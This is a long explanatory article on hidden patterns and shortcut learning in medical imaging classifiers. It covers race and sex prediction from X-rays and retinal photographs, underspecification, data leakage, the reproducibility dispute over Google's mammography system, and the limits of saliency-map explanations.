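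Networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative training images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in simpler models, so the networks' complexity was not the cause. The performance gap also remained when they counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the gap was not simply due to patients whose lungs looked normal.

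They tested one shortcut by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the network was probably not just reacting to a disturbed image.

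DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both the original and the new hospitals, a network that has learned to recognise men will pass a test on the new images without detecting anything in the lungs. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The experiments do not quite establish this, because they show that some shortcuts could work at both sets of hospitals but do not measure how much those shortcuts improved the networks' performance.

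Other shortcuts may work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It would be right about treated patients in any hospital that uses such tubes but might miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) set out to produce an absurd result. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, and numbered over 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ZME Science reports scores of 63% for beans and 73% for beer.

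The correlation between knee X-rays and beer drinking may be real, even though no doctor believes that beer leaves a visible mark on the knee. Men have larger knees on average and drink more beer, and people at different clinics may have different diets. A network that combined a few such clues could predict beer drinking in new patients too. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The network's success would not show that beer affects the knee. Hill and colleagues, quoted by Murphy in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, say that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing".

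If the researchers had chosen a plausible trait, such as diabetes risk, the same scores might have looked like a discovery. Many hidden patterns are similarly hard to dismiss, because nobody knows enough about the mechanism to call them absurd.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough attempt to find the source of a hidden pattern. They trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. On chest X-rays from three American collections, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 when the training and test images came from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 when they came from different ones. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans,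 with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 in external tests, and from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81.

Gichoya and colleagues report that radiologists widely believe this task is almost impossible for people, but do not report testing any. The evidence that people cannot do it is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cannot tell a person's sex from a retinal image.

The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body build might reveal race if average weight differs between groups. But body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 when the researchers compared patients of similar body-mass index. The second result is more informative because it shows that the images contain information about race beyond body-mass index, rather than only that the index is a poor predictor by itself.

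Some diseases are more common in some groups, so a network might infer race from signs of disease. Predicting race from the disease labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. On X-rays with no recorded disease, the networks still scored 0.91 to 0.95, so they could infer race without the labelled diseases. However, a network trained on data in which every group had the same distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may partly explain the lower score.

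Bone density also differs on average between Black and White Americans. Bone appears bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of the images. The AUC for identifying Black patients remained about 0.95. Bone density is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. In mammograms, predicting race from breast density and age gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with the network's 0.81.

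A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached an AUC of 0.65. The bell-curve formula from the retinal example converts this to a separation of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 2.66 for a network with an AUC of 0.97. The squares of the separations add when cues are independent, so these factors would account for only about 4% of the signal.

Other experiments tested whether the signal came from a particular part of the image. The researchers divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Removing any one square made little difference, so a marker in one corner could not be the only source of the signal.

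They also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks could predict race from either kind of image, even when high-pass filtering left the radiologists on the team unable to tell that the pictures were X-rays. When the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the networks still did better than chance, though much worse than before. Therefore, neither fine detail nor broad shape can be the only source of the signal.

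### Why elimination did not find the cause

These experiments rule out several simple explanations, but Gichoya and colleagues could not say what the networks detect, partly because they could test only explanations that someone had thought of and for which they had data. For example, nobody had recorded how each patient stood or every setting a technician chose.

Removing one thing at a time also works poorly when the same information appears in several places. If each of the nine squares reveals a patient's race, removing any one of them barely lowers the network's accuracy, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The same problem arises when testing possible causes. A network that can use either bone density or image contrast may still do well when only one of them is removed, even if nothing else in the image reveals race.

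Gichoya and colleagues argue that differences in how hospitals take X-rays do not explain their networks' performance. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine still worked, and in two of the collections all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption could be wrong, because two patients at the same hospital can have different kinds of X-ray if one can stand in front of the machine and the other has to stay in bed.

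Later work suggests that how the image is taken and stored explains part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, threw away the arrangement of the pixels and kept only a count of how many had each shade of grey. Race was still partly predictable from these counts. They contain no shapes, so some of the signal must lie in overall brightness and contrast. Tissue affects both, but so do the exposure settings and the software that processes the image.

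*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links race recognition to the way the X-rays were taken. It also reports that correcting for these factors reduces underdiagnosis (ill patients wrongly classified as healthy) in the groups where it was most common. The correction would be useful to hospitals even though nobody has found the whole cause.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that compares two sets of radiology images and puts the differences into words. Its developers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and then used the system to compare the groups. Most of the differences it found concerned procedure and context, not anatomy. This supports the idea that the images differ partly because hospitals took them differently. It is weak evidence against an anatomical cause, because the system will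 tend to miss differences that there are no words for, which may include a hidden pattern.

Given this evidence, image acquisition is probably a partial cause. The evidence does not show that acquisition explains an AUC of 0.97, or that nothing in the body contributes.

### Encoding an attribute is different from using it

If a network can predict race from an X-ray, a network trained to find disease might use race as a shortcut, even if race is left out of the input. The same applies to age and sex. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) describes a classifier for severe thickening of the heart muscle that receives chest X-rays without the patient's age or sex, but the X-rays can reveal both.

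Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models "appear to make use of this capability" when they produce worse results for some groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a common test cannot establish this. The test starts with a network trained to detect disease. The network's earlier layers turn an X-ray into a list of about a thousand numbers, and its last layer combines these numbers into a diagnosis. Researchers keep the earlier layers fixed, replace the last one and train the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, they may conclude that the disease model had learned about race.

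A model's earlier layers can contain enough information to predict race without its diagnosis depending on race. Suppose those layers produce just two numbers, *u* and *v*, which are independent and have equal variance. The disease layer calculates *u* + *v*. A new layer could calculate *u* − *v* and predict race perfectly. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the diagnosis may not depend on race even though both layers use the same two numbers.

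Glocker and colleagues applied the test to several networks, using X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. A network trained to detect disease gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for race. One trained only on photographs of everyday objects gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even a network with random parameters gave 0.67 to 0.75. A positive result therefore shows that the network's earlier layers have preserved information about race, which almost any network will do to some extent.

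Glocker and colleagues also trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its disease predictions were about as accurate as before, and the directions in its internal numbers that best separated races largely differed from those that separated healthy and ill patients. This is some evidence that the disease predictions did not depend heavily on race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak connections. Some of their statistical tests also found associations between race and the disease scores.

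Differences in error rates are also hard to interpret. Glocker and colleagues set a threshold so that the network wrongly reported "no finding" in 20% of X-rays that did have a finding. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. After the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, these rates fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the gap seems to come from differences between the groups of patients in the test data. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a gap remained in the balanced CheXpert data, where the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

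*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also attributes such differences to the use of one threshold for everyone. It compares patients by type of health insurance as well as by race, sex and age. Insurance is not a physical trait, so a network could predict it from an X-ray only by using something associated with it. Age is an obvious candidate because Medicare, a US public insurance scheme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

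MIT News (2024), by contrast, describes a study in which the models that were best at predicting demographic attributes also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, as one would expect if they used these attributes as shortcuts. But this is a correlation between models, and some other property of a model might increase both. The two studies are compatible, since some disease models may use race while others retain information about it without using it.

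### Unintelligible features can still be useful

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that a feature can be a real signal even if it means nothing to people. An adversarial example is an image with a slight alteration that people don't notice but that changes a classifier's answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these alterations change features that do predict the label but that people do not perceive. Many researchers had previously regarded the changed answers as a kind of malfunction.

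Their definition starts with a feature *f*, which assigns a number to each image *x*. The label *y* is +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an opponent has chosen the most damaging small change δ to each image:

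E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered photographs until a classifier assigned each one to a different category. For example, an invisible alteration to a picture of a dog might make the classifier output "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and trained a new network on a collection of these apparently mislabelled images. The new network labelled unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. It had never been trained on a picture that looked like a cat and had the label "cat", so it must have learned from the invisible alterations.

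Ilyas and colleagues show that a feature can be both useful and unintelligible, but not that it will work elsewhere or that it has anything to do with a disease. The ordinary photographs they used for testing came from the same collection as the ones they altered for training. Zech's pneumonia networks also did well on new images when those came from the hospitals that had supplied the training images.

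A feature can therefore be spurious without being unintelligible, and the reverse. A metal token is a spurious sign of pneumonia that anyone can see. A faint pattern in the heart's electrical activity might be a real sign of weak pumping even if no cardiologist ever learns to recognise it. Glocker and colleagues mention another possible example, networks that predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients feel. These networks may detect damage that doctors overlook, an explanation that is much more plausible for pain than for beer. But it is plausible because of what people know about knees, and the network's score would be the same if it had found a shortcut.

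### Tests and their limits

External validation, which tests a classifier at a new hospital, can expose a shortcut that exists only at the original one. But a good result may come from a shortcut that exists at both, such as the patient's sex or a chest tube. A poor result doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have sicker patients or label X-rays differently. Testing at several varied hospitals is better than testing at one, since fewer shortcuts will work at all of them.

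Researchers can also calculate accuracy separately for each hospital, department and machine. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 overall but 0.805 and 0.733 when calculated separately, which required no new data. Researchers can also test how well the suspected shortcut predicts the label by itself, as Zech and colleagues did when they sorted X-rays by hospital. Both checks require a record of the shortcut. For the reversed emergency department images, researchers would have needed to know which department took each one.

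Another test is to hide the part of the image that ought to matter. If a network can still diagnose lung disease when a black patch covers the lungs, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from this test. For glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, comparing accuracies revealed no sign of shortcuts, but the researchers point out that a network may still use the wrong feature within the right region. Masking results are also hard to interpret when humans cannot see the pattern, because nobody knows which region ought to matter. For example, a signal for sex outside the optic disc could come from anatomy that nobody has studied.

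Changing the suspected feature gives more direct evidence that a network uses it, as the swapped markers did for COVID-19. *RoentMod* extends this approach with a model that generates altered chest X-rays, so researchers can change one finding and see how a classifier responds. The altered image must be realistic, or the classifier may respond to traces of the editing. Researchers also can edit only features they can specify, such as a metal token, so they cannot remove an unknown pattern and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

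A better test for an unknown pattern would be to photograph the same people again on another day, with a different camera and technician. If the network's prediction for each person stays the same, the signal probably comes from the person, even if nobody can describe it. The network is probably detecting the camera if its predictions change with the camera. Retinal photographs are easy to repeat, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to radiation for no medical benefit. Repeating the X-ray also wouldn't remove some differences in procedure, because a patient who cannot stand will be X-rayed in bed both times.

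A signal that appears in every image of the same patient can still reflect something other than what the network was meant to detect. The network that seemed to estimate testosterone from retinal photographs was mainly detecting sex. Training separate networks for men and women exposed the mistake. The same method can show whether a network is detecting age, race or another disease instead of the condition of interest, but only if the dataset includes that attribute and has enough patients in each group.

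## Why are these results hard to reproduce?

Most of the tests for shortcuts require access to the network, the images or the patients, and researchers at other institutions often have none of these. Researchers also use "reproduce" for several different checks, and a classifier can pass one and fail another.

*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) uses three categories of reproducibility from earlier work. A result is technically reproducible if the same code and data give the same numbers. It is statistically reproducible if the numbers stay about the same when someone resamples the data or changes the random choices made in training. It is conceptually reproducible if the claim also holds for similar data, models or tasks. For hidden patterns, it helps to separate conceptual reproduction into testing a finished model on new patients and finding the pattern without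 the model.

| Check | What the second team does | What success shows | What usually prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Runs the original code on the original data | The published numbers follow from the code and data | Private data, unreleased code |
| Retraining | Trains a new model by the same method | The result does not depend on one lucky training run | Missing settings, different random seeds or data order |
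| Testing elsewhere | Runs the finished model on new patients | The model works outside its original data | Unreleased parameters, different patients or equipment |
| Confirming by another method | Looks for the pattern without the model | The pattern is more than a product of the model | Nobody knows what to measure, and nobody can check by eye |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the photographs.

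Rerunning the code is the weakest check, because code with a mistake in it gives the same wrong number every time. Wu and colleagues still treat it as the basis for the other checks, since researchers without the code and data cannot find out why a result changed at another hospital. They are less strict about testing elsewhere, because a model that works for only one group of patients may still be useful to that group.

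### Rebuilding the retinal classifier

Google's team did not share the network that predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck and colleagues therefore could not rerun it or test it on new patients, so they trained their own on UK Biobank photographs, using 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Their network was 82.9% accurate, which they described as a reproduction of the Google result.

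The 97% is an AUC and the 83% is an accuracy, so they can't be compared directly. The bell-curve model gives a rough conversion. If the scores of men and women are *d* standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy with equal numbers of each sex is Φ(*d*/2). An AUC of 0.97 means that *d* is about 2.66, which gives an accuracy of 91%, and an accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. The conversion works fairly well for Korot's UK Biobank model, which had an AUC of 0.93. It gives an accuracy of 85%, and the measured accuracy was 86.5%. So the rebuilt network was probably worse than Google's, but by much less than the difference between 97% and 83%. Google had also trained on American photographs and had far more data.

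Dieck's team retrained a classifier with new code on part of the same data. Their success shows that the result does not depend on Google's software, but it could still depend on a quirk in how UK Biobank took its photographs, because both networks were trained on that collection. The team put their model online, so others can test it on photographs from elsewhere.

Dieck and colleagues also tried to find out what the network was detecting. One hypothesis was that it detected a patchwork of slightly different light-sensitive cells in women's retinas. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might produce such a patchwork. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and no Y, so they should have no patchwork, and a network that relied on it should often have classified them as male. The actual network classified 33 of 36 photographs from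 this group as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis. The result makes the patchwork an unlikely main cue, but a network that adds up many faint cues could lose this one and still give the same answer.

The researchers looked for the cues by covering one small area of the photograph at a time with a grey square and recording how much the network's score changed. Repeating this across the whole picture produces an occlusion map. The area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 such maps, and the centre of the macula did in about half. The researchers then drew boxes around the fovea and the optic disc in 15,000 photographs, but neither the size nor the position of the boxes separated men from women well.

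Dieck and colleagues looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and noticed that the angle between the upper and lower blood vessels branching from the optic disc tended to be narrower in women. Yamashita's group had already found a similar feature by starting from earlier research on the shape of the eyeball and measuring the vessels. This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to confirming the pattern by another method. The two findings are not entirely independent, since Dieck and colleagues were responding to Yamashita's paper, but any laboratory can measure the angle without a neural network.

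Visible features such as the vessel angle seem to account for only a little of what the network detects. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that taught people to use these features, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested them on another 50. The 210 participants averaged 54%, which was significantly better than chance, but ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. (The paper counts 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, which makes 220.) The top participants scored around 70%, but this could be luck. If all 210 had a 54% chance of getting each photograph right, about three of them would score 70% or more.

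People's confidence in classifying the photographs also did not correlate significantly with the network's confidence on the same photographs. If the network relied mainly on the vessel angle, photographs with an obvious angle should have been easy for both.

### Equal scores from different models

If another team retrained the network and got the same AUC, the new network might still use different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which of these models the researchers get.

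Suppose that both the colour of the retina and the angle of its vessels reveal a person's sex in photographs from one kind of camera. One network might rely mostly on colour and another mostly on the angle, with equal accuracy. A new camera that changes the colours would then make the first network less accurate but not the second. Dieck's team may have unintentionally made their network rely more on the angle by processing the photographs, which increased contrast and evened out colour. Yamashita's group had found a difference in colour between the sexes, but Dieck's team found none and attributed this to the processing.

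D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed on ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The networks had the same design and training photographs, and differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers compared them on 3,712 standard test photographs and on 287 from a type of camera that had supplied no training data. Their AUCs varied more on the new camera, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain this (*p* = 0.007).

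Two of the networks also gave similar probabilities for the familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera, which the standard test would not have revealed. A doctor who relied on one network's estimate of a 30% risk of disease could have been seriously misled by the same estimate from the other.

Underspecification differs from the failure of the pneumonia networks, where a shortcut worked on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues argue that two identically trained networks should fail in the same way when there is such a shortcut. With underspecification, one may fail while the other works, so a hospital cannot assume that a retrained network will behave like the one in the published trial.

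Two equally accurate classifiers can also disagree about many individual patients. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients, and their errors are independent. The first is right and the second wrong for 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of patients, and the reverse is true for another 9%, so they disagree on 18% of patients. They are both right for 81% and both wrong for 1%, so when they agree they are almost always correct. When they disagree, each is right half the time, and a doctor cannot use their overall accuracy to choose between them.

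Networks trained in the same way tend to share errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network to classify everyday photographs. The copies were about 76% accurate on the standard test, and pairs of them disagreed on 16% of the photographs on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 37%. But they disagreed on 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of the standard test photographs of those objects. Two medical classifiers that are each 90% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of cases, depending on how many errors they share.

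Researchers can deal with much of this by training several copies of a classifier with different random seeds and reporting how much their performance varies, overall and on unfamiliar equipment. They also need to release the copy they tested, because the same training procedure can produce different copies.

### Leakage between training and test data

Sometimes a result fails to reproduce because it was never correct. One cause is data leakage, in which information that a model would not have in real use gets into its training or testing. A simple case is putting images of a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set, but other cases are harder to notice.

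Suppose researchers have photographs of 100 men and 100 women and take 10,000 measurements from each photograph, none of which has anything to do with sex. They keep the 100 measurements that differ most between the men and the women, and then set aside half of the photographs for testing. By chance, each chosen measurement will differ between the sexes by about 0.41 standard deviations across the 200 photographs. Adding up all 100 separates the men from the women by about 4.1 standard deviations, so the AUC on the test photographs will be Φ(4.1/√2), or more than 0.99. On new people it will be 0.5. The mistake was to choose the measurements before setting aside the test photographs, which let the test answers influence the choice.

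*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected surveys of such errors and identified eight types of leakage. Its table includes a review of 62 radiology papers that found problems in all 62, and a medical review that found them in 21 of 24. It counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, although the journal version (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives 294. Princeton University's running list of the same title had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Leakage is therefore widespread, but these totals don't measure the share of all papers it affects, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

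Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed papers claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage came from leakage in every case, and no one could have found any of the errors by reading the papers alone. Peer reviewers usually have little else to check. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a newsletter article about their work, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage in it.

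Leakage is harder to suspect when humans cannot see the pattern a classifier is supposed to detect. If someone claimed that a program could diagnose skin cancer perfectly from blurred photographs, dermatologists would object that the photographs do not show enough. But nobody knew how accurately a person's sex could be predicted from an image of the retina, so no AUC would have looked too high.

### The dispute over Google's mammography system

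In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system outperformed radiologists in some settings at detecting breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). They did not release the training code, because it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody else could verify the result. Google's paper omitted the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment in training) for two of the system's three networks, and the settings for randomly altering the training images. The critics suggested that Google publish the code, even if it would not run elsewhere, along with small artificial examples and the trained parameters. If privacy prevented the release of the mammograms, Google could publish the model's predictions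 and the correct answers, or let independent investigators examine the data. Without such materials, they wrote, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

McKinney and colleagues replied that any researcher could apply for access to the larger of their two collections, a British database called OPTIMAM, and that another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system that had not given Google the right to share them. The researchers supplied the missing settings in an addendum but refused to release the trained model, because regulators might treat it as a medical device, someone might misuse it, and its parameters might reveal information about the patients in the training data. They also argued that companies need to be able to earn money from medical technology.

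The reply is convincing about the data. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* cites this system as an example of a model trained on private data, but a database that researchers can apply to use is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and posting patients' images online. McKinney and colleagues also said that most of their work built on public software, and that much of the rest loaded data and coordinated Google's computers, which they considered of little scientific value. This is much less convincing, because leakage often happens in the code that loads and divides the data. They also did not respond to the proposal to publish predictions and correct answers, which would have let outsiders check the statistics without the model or the mammograms.

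*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an external test of a later version of the system. The test used mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services and 39 months of follow-up records. The system identified 54.1% of the cancers that appeared in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist or other trained reader to examine each mammogram. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

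This is good evidence that the system works outside its training data, but it does not reproduce the 2020 result. The researchers changed the model's design between versions, and several of them work for Google, so outsiders would still need access to either version to reproduce it independently.

A change of equipment can also change the results. In the same test, the system flagged 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an older scanner and 10.9% of those whose mammograms came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. Some of the difference could come from the women themselves, but the same problem appeared when Kelly and colleagues ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier. At one of the two screening services, the system flagged 11.3% of women, compared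 with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. After two weeks they raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 both in the London test and in older mammograms that the researchers rescored in the same way. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts, but at the old threshold it flagged more women than the researchers wanted. A hospital could therefore have judged the transfer perfect from the AUC alone, or a failure from the false alarms alone.

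### What audits of medical machine learning have found

Wu and colleagues used automated searches to check 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in healthcare and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, all published between 2018 and 2024. They report that 74% used private data or did not share code. Sharing was much more common at the conferences. About 60 to 70% of conference papers mentioned a public dataset, compared with 25% of PubMed papers. Fewer than 20% of PubMed papers linked to code.

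The automated searches made mistakes, so the researchers checked 30 papers by hand. The searches had found public data in 33% of these papers, but the true figure was 50%. This error hardly affects the main conclusion, because only 23% of the 30 papers shared code. At least 77% therefore lacked something an outsider would need, even if every dataset had been public. The searches may also overstate how reproducible the field's results are, since a link to code does not guarantee that the code is complete or runs.

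Smaller reviews in particular areas give similar results. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) found that 65 of 371 studies, or 17.5%, shared at least part of their code, sometimes only on request. The proportion rose only slightly, from 15.8% for studies published up to 2023 to 19% for later ones. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), two of nine studies shared both their data and the materials needed to repeat the work. A 2026 review of programs that assign diagnosis codes to medical notes, *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, judged only a small proportion of studies fully reproducible.

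Even with public data, a result is hard to reproduce if researchers do not say exactly which patients they used. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to reconstruct 28 studies that predicted deaths from the same hospital database. For more than half, the reconstructed group of patients was over 25% larger or smaller than the one reported, because the papers were too vague about who was included. Someone who then got a different accuracy could not tell whether the difference came from the model or the patients.

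### Obstacles that sharing would not remove

Researchers could avoid most of these failures by publishing their code, settings and rules for selecting patients, training several copies of each model, and setting test data aside before doing anything else. Privacy law restricts what they can do with images, but controlled access is possible, as with OPTIMAM, where applications take between 2 and 12 weeks. Different seeds and new scanners would still make results harder to reproduce, but they affect classifiers for both visible and hidden patterns. For example, the ten networks whose results varied on a new camera were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, which ophthalmologists can see.

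When two networks disagree about a visible disease, an ophthalmologist can examine the photographs and say which network is probably right. Disagreements about a pattern that humans can't see have to be checked against the reference standard, which can take years. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which panels of human readers reviewed cases that the mammography system or a human reader had flagged. The panels correctly dismissed many false alarms, but they also overruled the system on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these women's tumours were hard to spot and were found between screenings or at the next one. Without the 39 months of follow-up, the researchers would have counted most of these 93 correct results as the system's mistakes.

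Researchers also cannot describe a hidden pattern in a form that others can check without a classifier. Anyone with a retinal photograph can measure the vessel angle, but no one has identified the rest of the signal for sex. Another laboratory can look for it only by using the original network or training a new one. Learning faint cues takes a great many photographs, so few laboratories can train a network as accurate as Google's. Google's decision not to share its network therefore mattered more than it would have for a pattern that ophthalmologists could see.

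## Can explanation methods show what the model has found?

If researchers could say what a network detects in a retinal photograph, other laboratories could measure it without the network. Research groups therefore often use a second program to produce a post hoc explanation, an account of a network's output made after the network has been trained. For images, the most common kind is a heatmap, which colours the parts that most affect the output.

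### What a heatmap measures

The simplest heatmaps show gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how much the network's score for "male" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. An occlusion map, like those Dieck's team made of the retina, shows how much the score changes when a grey square covers each area in turn.

Both kinds of map show where the network is sensitive, but not which property of that area it uses. Suppose one network's score is the average brightness of a patch beside the optic disc, and another's is the variance of the brightness in the same patch, which is high if the patch contains many fine vessels. If the patch has *n* pixels with average brightness *m*, the gradient at a pixel of brightness *x* is 1/*n* for the first network and 2(*x* − *m*)/*n* for the second. Both gradients are zero outside the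 patch. A map of the gradients' size will therefore highlight the same patch for both networks, although one responds to brightness and the other to vessels.

Covering the patch with a grey square does not distinguish the two networks either, because it removes both the brightness and the vessels. If the grey matches the patch's average brightness, the first network's score stays the same, and the map wrongly marks the patch as irrelevant.

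Many medical studies use a method called Grad-CAM. An image network turns a photograph into a stack of coarse grids, each showing where one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids and keeps the positive values. VGG16, the network design that Delavari and colleagues used in 2023, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to final grids of 14 by 14 cells. The resulting map can highlight the optic disc, but it is too coarse to pick out a fine vessel.

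Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that common metaphors, such as saying a heatmap shows what a network is "looking at" or "attending to", can hide what a model computes and create a false sense of understanding.

### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

A heatmap should at least change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of this. One replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. The other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what distinguishes the categories. If the heatmaps still look the same, they cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

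Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation sharpens a gradient map by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) uses a handwritten zero to illustrate the problem. For most methods, the map from a network trained on random labels looks very similar to the map from a properly trained one. Some numerical measures did distinguish maps that looked alike, so a person comparing them by eye could miss the difference.

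Adebayo and colleagues compare some heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without any training. In a retinal photograph, it would trace the blood vessels and the rim of the optic disc, which retinal heatmaps also tend to highlight. Delavari and colleagues report that the maps for Google's sex classifier highlighted the optic disc in 78% of samples and the vessels in 71%. These percentages are weak evidence that the network used those structures, unless the method gives different maps for an untrained network.

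*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied the same tests to a network with an AUC of 0.98 for detecting an abnormality. The researchers also measured how well each map overlapped with a box marking the abnormality. When they randomised the network, Grad-CAM's maps became much worse, as they should. Gradient maps and the maps from two more elaborate methods hardly changed.

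Gradient maps had passed in the 2018 study, so the result seems to depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports this explanation. Almost any method will highlight the only prominent object in a picture, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave visibly different maps for random networks, so both passed. Guided backpropagation may be better than the 2018 result suggests, but nobody can assume that it works on a new kind of image.

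Passing the test also shows only that a map depends on the model's parameters, and such a map can still be wrong. To check whether a map is right, researchers need to know what the network uses, as they did when they built pictures with several objects.

### When the viewer cannot see the pattern

Doctors can catch some misleading explanations of visible patterns. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights a metal token at the edge of the X-ray, any radiologist will know something is wrong. If it highlights a cloudy area of the lung, the radiologist can look there and decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

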